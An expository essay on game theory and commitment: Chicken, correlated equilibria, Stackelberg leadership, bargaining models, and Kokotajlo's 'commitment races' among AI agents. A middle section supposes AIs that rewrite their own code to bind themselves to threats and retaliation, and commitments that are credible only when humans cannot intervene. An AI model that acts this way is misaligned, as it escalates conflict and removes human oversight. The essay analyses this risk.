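# Commitment races and the assumption that learning agents start in equilibrium

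## Games, equilibrium and commitment

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its main tool is the equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no player would gain by being the only one to change what they do. Analysts usually assume that the players are in equilibrium when the game begins, so that even the first move is a best response to everything the others do. Agents that have to learn how others behave have observed nothing when they make their first decision, so it is an open question whether analysts can still assume that they start in equilibrium.

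Demski (2019) ran into this question in *Defining Myopia*, an essay on learning systems, while trying to describe a system whose separate decisions serve different goals. Demski rejected one natural description, in which each decision point (each occasion on which the agent chooses) is a player in a game and all the players are in equilibrium. The agent has to learn, so "we can't talk about everything being in equilibrium from the beginning".

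The same doubt applies when several agents face one another, and it matters more when an agent cannot undo its first decision. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Working through one small game in full helps show what such agents gain and what the assumption that they start in equilibrium requires of them.

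### Chicken and its three equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as having a finite set of players, a finite list of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player would do at every point where she might have to choose. A player may also use a mixed strategy, picking among her pure strategies with set probabilities. Her payoff is then an expected value.

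A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other on a narrow road, and each must either swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
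|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could go straight and earn +1 instead of 0. A crash is also not an equilibrium, because either driver could swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. The other two outcomes, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, are equilibria. The driver going straight would drop from +1 to 0 by swerving, and the driver swerving would drop from −1 to −10 by going straight.

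There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash showed that a player in equilibrium puts probability only on pure strategies that are themselves best responses, so a driver who mixes must expect the same payoff from swerving as from going straight. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability *p*. Then:

- swerving earns −1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = −*p*
- going straight earns −10 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 11*p*

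The two expected payoffs are equal when *p* = 1/10. If each driver goes straight one time in ten, neither can do better by changing only her own strategy. They crash in 1% of encounters, and each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, which is worse than the 0 they would get by both swerving.

Every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this general kind. Nash proved this by constructing a continuous rule that takes any set of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities toward pure strategies that would earn her more. By a theorem of Brouwer's, the rule leaves some set of strategies unchanged, and at that point no player can earn more by switching to another strategy. The proof shows that such a point exists, but not that players would reach it through repeated adjustment, even though the rule resembles people adjusting to one another.

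### Which equilibrium?

Chicken has three equilibria, and nothing in the definition of equilibrium favours one over the others. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, and the drivers face it as much as the analyst does. Suppose each driver privately settles on the equilibrium they like best. Each goes straight, expecting the other to swerve, and they crash even though each chose a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium.

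Nash reserved the word "solution" for games that avoid this difficulty. He called a game solvable if players can draw their strategies from different equilibria and still end up in an equilibrium, which is not the case in Chicken.

Sometimes a further principle narrows the choice between equilibria. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held for Nash's Nobel award, describes a criterion called risk dominance. For games with two players and two strategies each, it multiplies the losses that the two players would suffer by departing alone from an equilibrium, and selects the equilibrium with the larger product. In one of Nash's unsolvable examples the products are 30 and 6, and Nash had already remarked that tests showed a tendency toward the equilibrium whose product is 30.

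The criterion does not help in Chicken. At the equilibrium where the first driver goes straight, she would lose 1 by deviating and the second driver would lose 9, so the product is 9. At the other equilibrium the losses are swapped and the product is the same. Because the game is symmetric, the payoffs give no reason to favor one driver over the other. For the drivers to do better than the mixed equilibrium, something outside the payoffs has to distinguish them.

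A coin toss can coordinate the two drivers. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, tells one driver to go straight and the other to swerve. The driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, so she gets +1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. The driver told to swerve knows that the other is going straight, so he loses 1 by obeying and 10 by disobeying. Since neither gains by disobeying, they never crash, and each has an expected payoff of ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0.

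This is a correlated equilibrium: a joint distribution of play in which no player gains by departing from the action recommended to them, so long as the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and so is any lottery over Nash equilibria, such as the referee's coin. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that for two players the condition comes down to a list of linear inequalities. Write *P*(*a*, *c*) for the probability that the referee recommends *a* to the first driver and *c* to the second, and *u* for the first driver's payoff. For every recommended action *a* and every alternative *b*,

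Σ *P*(*a*, *c*) × [*u*(*a*, *c*) − *u*(*b*, *c*)] ≥ 0, summing over *c*,

and likewise for the second driver. In this game of Chicken the inequalities have a simple meaning. Each outcome in which exactly one driver goes straight must be at least nine times as likely as a crash, and both swerving must be at most nine times as likely as either of those outcomes. The mixed equilibrium, with its probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, sits exactly on every one of these limits.

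Private recommendations can sometimes give players a higher average payoff than any lottery over Nash equilibria. Aumann used a milder version of Chicken in which each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. A referee picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal chances, and tells each driver only what she should do. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so she expects 4 if she obeys and 3.5 if she disobeys. Both drivers average 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium. In the matrix above, no referee could improve on the coin for both drivers, because their payoffs never add up to more than zero.

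The coin works only if both drivers already know what each side means and expect each other to act on it. Two strangers meeting for the first time have no such understanding.

### What a commitment is worth

A driver can also decide the outcome by herself, and benefit, by giving up one of her options. Suppose the first driver locks her steering wheel straight and the second driver sees her do it. He now gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight, so he swerves. She gets +1, compared with 0 from the coin and −0.1 from the mixed equilibrium.

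Locking the wheel is a commitment, a choice of a future action, or of a rule for choosing it, that the player cannot later revise. Economists call a player in her position a Stackelberg leader. She commits first, and the other player sees her commitment before responding.

Whether the other player observes a commitment matters as much as the commitment itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry points out that the order in which players move in time has no strategic importance in itself. If one firm fixes its marketing campaign months before a rival does, but the rival decides without knowing about it, the two are in effect moving simultaneously. The entry also tells the story of the conqueror Cortez, who burned his ships on landing in Mexico and made sure the Aztecs could see the fire. In Chicken, a driver who locks her wheel unseen doesn't influence the other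 driver, and if he has locked his as well, they both lose 10.

The commitment also has to bind. Suppose the first driver chooses in full view of the second and announces beforehand that he will go straight whatever she does. If she believes him, she swerves, and he never has to carry out the threat. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, since neither driver gains by changing plans alone. Yet if she did go straight, he would rather swerve than crash.

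Reinhard Selten proposed subgame-perfect equilibrium to exclude such cases. It requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand as a game of its own, including the parts that nobody expects to reach. The second driver's threat fails this requirement. The threat would work if he could fit his car with a device that held it on course whatever she did, and show her the device before she chose. He would then be the leader, even though she would still act first on the road.

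Whether players can bind themselves is therefore part of the description of a game. In the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, Harsanyi distinguished cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, from non-cooperative games, in which they cannot. To study commitment with non-cooperative tools, an analyst has to model it as a move, such as locking the wheel, that a player must decide to make at a particular time. Assuming equilibrium from the start means assuming that this decision, too, is already a best response to the other players' strategies.

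### Two readings of equilibrium

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect players to be in equilibrium. Giocoli (2004) recounts in *Nash Equilibrium*, a history of the concept, that the section containing them was left out of the version published in 1951, and that economists spent decades without the reason that might have interested them most.

On one reading, equilibrium is a conclusion that players reach by reasoning. Nash supposed that a rational prediction of play should be unique, that the players could work it out, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to act otherwise. Only an equilibrium meets the last condition, because any other prediction would give at least one player a reason to depart from it.

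The argument applies to a game played only once, so in principle it could justify equilibrium at the first decision. But it requires the players to know the whole structure of the game, and Nash called the interpretation "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing" one. It also requires a unique prediction of how the game will be played, and there is none for Chicken.

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, that does not fully justify playing it. The first player should play her part only if she believes that the second will play his, and he has reason to play his only if he believes that she will play hers. Aumann remarked that many people would find this reasoning circular, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

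Later theorists tried to close the gap by specifying what players must know. Giocoli cites Tan and Werlang's 1988 result that if the players' payoffs, rationality and beliefs are all common knowledge, then the beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann made weaker assumptions and reached a weaker conclusion. In his theorem, each player maximises expected payoff given her information, and all players share a common prior, so their beliefs differ only because their information does. Play then forms a correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

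These conditions are hard to justify for agents who must learn. Tan and Werlang assume that players begin with common knowledge of one another's beliefs, and Aumann assumes that they begin with the same prior over everything, including how each of them will act. The theorems do not describe how agents who have never met would acquire such knowledge.

Nash's other answer, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation, treats equilibrium as a resting point of learning or selection. The participants need not understand the game or reason well. Nash imagined a large population for each position in the game, with players repeatedly drawn at random from each population to play. They learn from experience how well each strategy does, and eventually use only those that do best. If the frequencies of the strategies are stable, they form a Nash equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken can then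 describe two populations, each with one driver in ten who always goes straight, without any driver having to randomise.

Nash assumed those stable frequencies rather than deriving them. In the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, the economist Jörgen Weibull examined what happens when players adjust their strategies over time. He found that if players drift toward strategies with above-average payoffs, including ones that nobody currently uses, then any state in which play stops changing is a Nash equilibrium. If they only imitate one another, play can also settle in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. For example, if every driver in two populations swerves, they all keep swerving because there is no one going straight to copy, even though going straight would give a payoff of +1. Weibull showed that this cannot happen if every strategy is in use at the start and play converges.

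Whether learning converges to equilibrium depends on the learning rule. In one favourable case, Block, Fudenberg and Levine (2019) found in *Learning dynamics with social comparisons and limited memory* that agents who remember only the last period and see only the overall distribution of payoffs come close to Nash equilibrium in most games.

Giocoli argues that game theorists came to use equilibrium to avoid the problem of learning. The mass-action reading addresses learning, but it places equilibrium at the end of a process of adjustment, so it does not support assuming equilibrium at the first decision. It also assumes that players can keep revising what they do. A driver who locks her wheel at the first encounter gives up that ability before she has any experience to learn from, and the drivers who meet her afterwards have to adapt to a choice that did not result from learning.

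## How a commitment race works

A driver who locks her wheel at the first encounter knows nothing about the other driver, but she may have a good reason not to wait until she learns something. Kokotajlo gives a general version of that reason.

### Why it pays to commit first

The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, which Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about. If another agent has rigged the situation so that giving in is the best option left, it gives in, just as it would if bad luck had produced the same situation. (An agent that refuses unfair demands even at a cost to itself, which is Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to the problem, falls outside the definition.)

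Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up and comply with credible threats, and bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. When two of them meet, each knows that the other will treat any commitment it learns of as fixed and respond as best it can, so each wants to commit first. In Chicken, that means locking the steering wheel, and in dividing a pie, it means committing to demand most of it. An agent that expects threats also wants to commit first, because threatening it is pointless if the other agent learns in time that it has committed never to give in.

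Waiting gives these agents information, but having it puts them at a disadvantage. Once an agent knows what the others have committed to, its best option is to adapt to them, so it does. To escape their influence, it has to commit before it finds out.

Concern for reputation often deters agents from giving in to threats. A consequentialist child, for example, won't hand over her lunch money to a bully if she thinks it will invite more bullying later. Kokotajlo's claim is about cases where the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, that the immediate threat outweighs this concern. Repeated interaction does not always help either. According to the folk theorem, almost any outcome of an indefinitely repeated game can be an equilibrium if the players are patient, including outcomes that heavily favour whoever committed first.

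The danger comes from commitments that agents make without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and discover the difference, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

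Both standards are respectable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 66⅔ and the second 33⅓, because each then gets two-thirds of its maximum. If each AI has adopted the standard that favours it, each regards the other's reasonable request as attempted bullying and has committed itself to retaliate.

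Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early applies before an agent is capable enough to foresee this problem and choose better commitments. An agent will weigh the benefit of committing early against the benefit of learning more, but the pressure will still make it commit much sooner than would otherwise be wise. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which increases the total they can win, or stopping and taking the larger share. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each would like to stop just before the other does.

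Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by altering its own code, and might more easily convince others that it had. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and may care less about their reputation because they don't expect to live among powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. And people do make brutal threats, especially where no authority governs them.

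*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that people might deliberately give AI agents the power to bind themselves, because others could then trust the agents more easily. But some commitments are credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over more control. Several parties could do this with incompatible commitments.

These are reasons to take the problem seriously, but Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

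### Logical time

An agent can commit first even if it acts later by the clock. In Kokotajlo's description, each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own subjective timeline, and at each point it yields to the commitments it has learned of so far. It can learn of a commitment by predicting it. Suppose the second driver makes his plans on Monday, and he knows the first driver well enough to be sure that she will lock her wheel on Tuesday. His plan to swerve responds to her commitment, even though he makes the plan a day before she commits.

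Demski uses the term logical time for this ordering, in which a decision comes after any decision it depends on, regardless of when each is made. Demski offers this informal idea as an aid to intuition. In one of Demski's examples, a chess player considers moving her bishop. She plays out the rest of the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her actual move comes after the imagined game in logical time because it depends on that game.

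The other example is the puzzle of Parfit's Hitchhiker. A man is stranded in the desert, and a passing driver will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive. She is an expert at reading faces, and she predicts whether he will pay from her experience of how people's expressions relate to what they later do. By the clock, she decides before he pays. But her choice depends on his, so his decision comes first in logical time. If he would refuse to pay once he was safe, she can tell, and she leaves him in the desert.

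Agents that want to predict others try to be late in logical time, where they can take more of the others' decisions into account. In Chicken, however, it is in a sense better to be early. An agent that thinks for a long time can work out what a quicker, simpler agent will do and will then adapt to it, so the simpler agent can end up as the Stackelberg leader. Kokotajlo considers the case where many others can observe an agent's thoughts and base their own decisions on them. The agent then cannot bluff, and it is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer. It might respond by becoming updateless, which is like making many commitments at once.

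### The race as a game

The cost of a race can be worked out for the game of Chicken in the previous section. Suppose that before the drivers approach each other, each of them either locks her wheel straight or waits, without seeing what the other does. A driver who waits then sees whether the other has locked, and swerves if so. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes straight one time in ten and expects −0.1. The choice between locking and waiting is then a game of its own:

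| | Second driver waits | Second driver locks |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver waits** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, +1 |
| **First driver locks** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

As in Chicken itself, there are two equilibria in which one driver locks and the other waits, and one in which both randomise. To find it, let *q* be the probability that the other driver locks. Then:

- locking earns −10 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 − 11*q*
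- waiting earns −1 × *q* − 0.1 × (1 − *q*) = −0.1 − 0.9*q*

These are equal when *q* = 1.1/10.1, or about 10.9%. In about 1.2% of encounters both drivers lock, and they always crash. In about 79.4% both wait, and they crash in 1% of those, which adds another 0.8%. The total crash risk is therefore about 2%, compared with 1% when nobody could lock. Each driver's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to about −0.2.

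Both drivers would be better off if neither car had a lock. But a driver who visibly removed only her own lock would do even worse than she does with it, because the other driver would then lock every time and leave her with a payoff of −1.

More chances to lock make the problem worse. If the drivers have one additional chance to lock before the race just described, the crash risk is about 2.9% and each driver's expected payoff is −0.29. As the number of chances grows, the crash risk rises toward 10% and each driver's expected payoff falls toward −1, which is what she would get by always swerving while the other driver goes straight.

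A better arrangement for drivers who wait does not remove the race. Suppose two waiting drivers would toss the fair coin, so that each expects 0 when both wait instead of −0.1. The table is now exactly the matrix of Chicken, with locking in place of going straight and waiting in place of swerving. The drivers face the same problem of selecting one of three equilibria, except that they are now choosing whether to commit instead of how to drive. If they randomise, each expects −0.1 again, so the chance to lock before the toss removes the coin's entire benefit. They could toss another coin to decide who may lock, but either might lock before that toss too.

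All these figures depend on each driver already knowing how often the other locks. If each were instead sure that the other would wait, both would lock and crash every time.

### When one player leads

Economists have studied the same decision in markets, where a firm that commits to its output first can force a rival to adjust. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, analysed a game that Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky had introduced in 1990. Each player must act in exactly one of two periods. Players who act in the same period can't see each other's choice, but a player who waits while the other commits sees the commitment before responding. Waiting itself carries no penalty. The race between the drivers is this game applied to Chicken, without the option of locking the wheel into a swerve, which would always earn −1.

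Their first result is that a mixed equilibrium of the original game can survive after these two periods are added only if neither player would gain by leading. If one player commits early to a randomly chosen action, the other does better to wait and respond to it. But if he is going to wait, she does better to commit to the leader's action than to randomise. In Chicken the leader gets +1 and a driver in the mixed equilibrium gets −0.1, so the original mixed equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium, and the worse one calculated above replaces it.

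All pure-strategy equilibria remain possible when players can choose when to move. Chicken therefore keeps both outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and the choice of timing does not determine which driver does which. Van Damme and Hurkens also define a stricter test, which a pure equilibrium passes only if no player would prefer to move first. Most games have no equilibrium that passes, and Chicken has none because the driver who swerves would always rather have moved first.

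Early commitment can go wrong even when the players want the same thing. In one example, two players each get 2 if they coordinate on one action, 1 if they coordinate on another, and 0 if they fail to coordinate. If they expect to coordinate badly in the second period, both may commit immediately to the action worth 1, as long as each expects the other to do so.

Hamilton and Slutsky considered two competing firms. Suppose the firms have equal costs, face a linear demand curve, and each earn 16 when they choose their output at the same time. If one firm leads, it earns 18 and its follower earns 9. If both commit to the leader's output, the price falls to the level of their costs and both earn nothing. Hamilton and Slutsky concluded that one firm would lead, but they couldn't say which. They also dismissed the possibility that both firms would commit in the first period to the output that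 earns them 16 each. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that ruling this out requires the firms to be sure how the second period would go. A firm that expects its rival to commit to that output may prefer to do the same if it fears overproduction in the second period.

van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, used risk dominance to predict which firm leads, and found that it is the one with lower costs. A numerical case of their model shows why. Let one firm's unit cost lie 12 below the price at which nobody would buy, and the other's 11 below it. Leading, instead of moving at the same time, earns the low-cost firm an extra 2.3 and the high-cost firm only 1.4. If both commit, the low-cost firm still makes a profit of 3.25 while its rival loses 2.5. Committing offers the high-cost firm less and exposes it to more, so it waits. The product of the losses from deviating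 is about 17.8 when the low-cost firm leads and 12.5 when the other does.

In Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, a difference between the players also decides the outcome, but the players become committed gradually. They announce what they will do at a fixed deadline. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but each change costs more as the deadline approaches, until it costs more than a player could gain from it. With two players and two actions each, there is almost always a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it doesn't depend on who moves when, provided that both players can revise their announcements often enough.

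In Chicken, the model favours the driver who has less to gain by backing down. Suppose the first driver's payoff from a crash is −8 instead of −10, while the second driver's is still −10. When both have announced that they will go straight, switching to a swerve would raise her payoff by 7 and his by 9, before subtracting the cost of switching. Once that cost rises past 7, she will not change course, but he still would. He can foresee this, so he announces a swerve at the start and avoids the cost of switching later. Caruana and Einav see a similar pattern in the competition between Boeing and Airbus to build a very large airliner. Boeing already sold the closest substitute, the 747, so it had more to gain from avoiding competition, and it withdrew.

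When the players are exactly alike, neither becomes bound before the other, and the order of moves matters again. The same can happen with three or more players. Chicken with its original payoffs is an exception of the first kind. Its two drivers are identical, so the models that predict a single leader do not predict which driver would lead.

Experiments cast doubt on these predictions even where the theory is clear. In *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999), people played Hamilton and Slutsky's game as rival firms. Outcomes with a single leader were extremely rare, and players often produced the quantities they would have chosen by moving at the same time. This may be because people think only a few steps ahead. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) assumes that players differ in how many steps of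 reasoning they carry out. With realistic numbers of steps, the model rules out the single-leader equilibria. It allows some players to delay and others to commit early to an output between the simultaneous-move level and the leader's.

### When both sides commit

In bargaining, a player chooses both how much to demand and when to commit. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely says that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave him worse off than walking away, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

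Schelling then imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first such offer wins, because the other party must accept it or get nothing. If the two sides bargain by letter, each offer binds its author on signing but reaches the other side only later. Two letters can then cross in the post and commit the sides to incompatible positions, so that no sale takes place. Schelling noticed that a party can benefit from being known to be unreachable, since no message can deter it from committing. Kokotajlo's agents gain the same advantage by not finding out what others have done.

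Real commitments are seldom so absolute. The seller could look for the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling also observed that the parties are often unsure how firmly they are bound. According to van Damme and Hurkens, he recognised in a 1960 book that the risk of a clash might lead a player not to commit at all, but he did not work out a formal solution.

Vincent Crawford modelled this formally in 1982. Two bargainers make demands at the same time, and if the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to back down. Each privately learns what backing down would cost. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's result that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium involves some chance of it when a high cost of backing down is unlikely. In that case, each bargainer is tempted to make a tough demand because the other will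 probably be able to back down, but sometimes neither can. Private information is important to this result. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) notes that in later models, where both sides know the costs and decide for themselves whether to back down, bargainers reach efficient agreements and commitment affects only who gets more.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen obtained a starker result in 2008, for bargainers who can bind themselves completely at a small cost. Pei (2025) restates their argument in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Suppose two people would split a pie equally if neither committed. Neither would pay to commit to half or less, since staying flexible is better. Each therefore knows that the other will only ever commit to more than half. Any two such commitments are incompatible, so committing to three-quarters is no safer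 than committing to the whole pie. A player does better by committing to the whole pie three times out of four, and otherwise staying flexible, than by always committing to three-quarters. The same reasoning rules out every commitment to less than the whole pie.

Three outcomes remain. In two of them, one player commits to the whole pie and the other gets nothing. In the third, both players randomise, and conflict is very likely. If the pie is worth 1 and a commitment costs 0.01, a player is indifferent between committing and staying flexible only when the other commits with probability *p* such that

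(1 − *p*) × 1 − 0.01 = (1 − *p*) × ½

which gives *p* = 98%. Both players then commit in about 96% of encounters and destroy the pie, and each expects to gain only 0.01.

The two drivers clashed far less often because a driver who meets a locked wheel loses only 1 by swerving, instead of 10 by crashing. A bargainer who faces a demand for the whole pie gets nothing by giving in, so if she clashes instead, she loses only what she gave up to make her own commitment. Races are therefore most destructive when yielding is almost as bad as clashing.

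Players can still clash when commitments are less reliable. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that when each attempt to commit succeeds only with probability *r*, the only remaining outcome is that both players try to commit and clash with probability *r*². At 90% reliability, they clash in 81% of encounters. Each player tries because the other's attempt might fail.

Moderate demands become possible again when agreements set precedents. In Pei's model, two players bargain repeatedly, and if neither commits, they divide the pie as they did the last time they reached agreement. A player who gives way today therefore weakens her position in later rounds. Pei proved that when players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to an equal share in almost every period. The game also has other equilibria, so the proof shows that fair commitments can be stable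 but does not show that players will arrive at them.

People do seem to arrive at them. Chlaß and Miettinen gave pairs of participants 12 euros to divide. A proposer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a responder, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. When responders could bind themselves in advance to reject offers below some amount, they should in theory have demanded 10 euros, but they demanded about half. When both sides could commit at the same time, both settled near an equal split, and after some practice with changing partners almost no pair failed to agree. Without commitments, pairs still failed to agree fairly often. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. The equal split also gave participants an obvious common standard, which Kokotajlo's two AIs lack.

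### When players wait

Bargainers who make incompatible commitments can still reach agreement if those commitments wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers whose commitments lapse at random moments and who can then make new ones. The two sides begin by committing to incompatible demands and agree only when one side's commitment lapses, so the conflict causes a delay, much like a war of attrition. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual terms.

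Caruana and Einav found that a player may also delay to control the other's choice. In one of their cases, an established firm prepares to fight a possible competitor, although fighting is expensive. It keeps up the preparations until entering the market would cost the competitor too much, and then abandons them, even though it pays more for switching late.

Players in *Brook no compromise* (Yao, 2024) wait for a different reason, which is to learn whom they are dealing with. Two groups must agree on one of two reforms to replace a policy that both dislike. At random moments, each group gets a chance to rule out the other's preferred reform for good. A group is hard if it would rather keep the existing policy than accept the other's preferred reform, and soft otherwise. Neither group initially knows the other's type.

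Hard groups commit at the first opportunity. Soft groups wait, because each day without a commitment makes it more likely that the opponent is soft too, since a hard opponent would probably have committed already if it could. They don't wait forever, because the opponent might commit first. A soft group that moves too early risks ruling out the only reform that a hard opponent would have accepted, which leaves both with the policy they dislike. Yao's example is the attempt by Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives to replace the Affordable Care Act in 2017. They brought a partial repeal to the floor, confident that the party's conservative wing would support it. The conservatives refused, and the existing law stayed in place.

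Kokotajlo expects the urge to commit early to outweigh the urge to learn, while in Yao's model the balance depends on what each side knows. If a leak reveals that one group is soft, its opponent no longer has a reason to wait and commits as soon as it can, whatever its own type. The exposed group then learns nothing from when its opponent commits, and it waits longer. It is less likely to get its preferred reform, but the negotiation is also less likely to fail. Even the possibility of leaks makes soft groups more patient.

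## One agent's decisions as players in a game

So far the players have been separate drivers, firms and bargainers. A single agent can raise the same problem, because it makes many decisions over time and may want something different each time. Someone who leaves her alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom is trying to control a choice she will make the next morning, when she will want to stay in bed. In *Defining Myopia*, Demski formalized the idea of treating each of the agent's decision points as a player.

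### When decisions want different things

Demski imagines an agent that takes a sequence of actions and receives a sequence of rewards. Write *f*ₙ(*i*) for the weight that the agent gives to reward *i* when it makes decision *n*. At decision *n* it then tries to maximise

Σ *f*ₙ(*i*) × *r*ᵢ, summing over *i*,

where *r*ᵢ is the size of reward *i*. Demski calls the whole collection of weights a generalized objective. It covers several familiar kinds of agent:

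- **Absolute myopia:** *f*ₙ(*i*) is 1 if *i* = *n* and 0 otherwise, so the agent considers only the very next reward.
- **Episodic myopia:** *f*ₙ(*i*) is 1 if *i* and *n* fall in the same episode, such as one game in a series, and 0 otherwise.
- **Exponential discounting:** *f*ₙ(*i*) is *c*ⁱ⁻ⁿ for present and future rewards, with *c* between 0 and 1, so each further step of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion.
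- **Hyperbolic discounting:** *f*ₙ(*i*) is 1/(1 + *i* − *n*) for present and future rewards, so the weight falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

If the weights are the same at every decision, the agent has one total to maximise, and a plan that is best at the first decision is still best at later ones. Exponential weights can be rewritten to meet this condition. The weight *c*ⁱ⁻ⁿ equals *c*ⁱ divided by *c*ⁿ, and *c*ⁿ is the same for every reward, so dropping the division by *c*ⁿ changes none of the agent's choices and leaves *c*ⁱ, which doesn't depend on *n*.

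Hyperbolic weights can't be rewritten this way. Suppose the agent can have 10 at step 5 or 15 at step 6. At step 0 it values these at 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and 15/7 ≈ 2.1, so it plans to wait. At step 5 it values them at 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10. An exponential discounter would compare 10 with 15*c* at both steps, so its choice wouldn't change.

Demski calls a generalized objective myopic if its weights can't be written without referring to *n*. Myopia isn't necessarily a defect, since the designer of a forecasting system may want it to predict each item as well as it can, rather than make one bad prediction so that later items are easier to predict.

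Such an agent's decisions don't all maximize the same total. Waiting is better under the weights at step 0, but taking the 10 is better under the weights at step 5. The best choice at step 0 also depends on what the agent will do at step 5, since preparing for a reward is pointless if the agent won't wait for it. The analyst therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium with the decision points as players, which is a list of choices, one per decision point, in which each choice is best under the weights at that point given all the others.

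The equilibrium can be bad by the agent's own preferences at every decision. Suppose the hyperbolic agent chooses at every step between 10 now and 15 one step later. It takes the 10 each time. But when at least seven more such choices remain, it would prefer always waiting, starting now, to never waiting. By its current weights, waiting now loses 2.5, and waiting at the next seven choices gains about 2.8.

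If the agent could strike a bargain among its decisions, it would wait every time and behave more like an agent with one consistent goal. Demski wants to rule such bargains out, because otherwise a myopic agent would be no different from an ordinary one. Demski uses the game to describe a single policy that does not make certain trade-offs, and does not regard the decision points as truly separate agents.

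Even exponential weights don't always keep an agent consistent when someone else predicts its choices. Demski's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second, less valuable box. If the agent meets this problem at long intervals, it may want to take both boxes each time, because its choice now cannot change what the closed box contains. Yet it would prefer to take only the closed box in future, and would commit itself to doing so.

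### The game between a person's selves

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether someone who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time will keep to her plan if she is free to reconsider and nothing unexpected happens. His answer depends on what determines the weight she gives a future pleasure. She may give more weight to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that reason doesn't change as the date approaches. But if the weight depends on how far away the date is, it changes every day.

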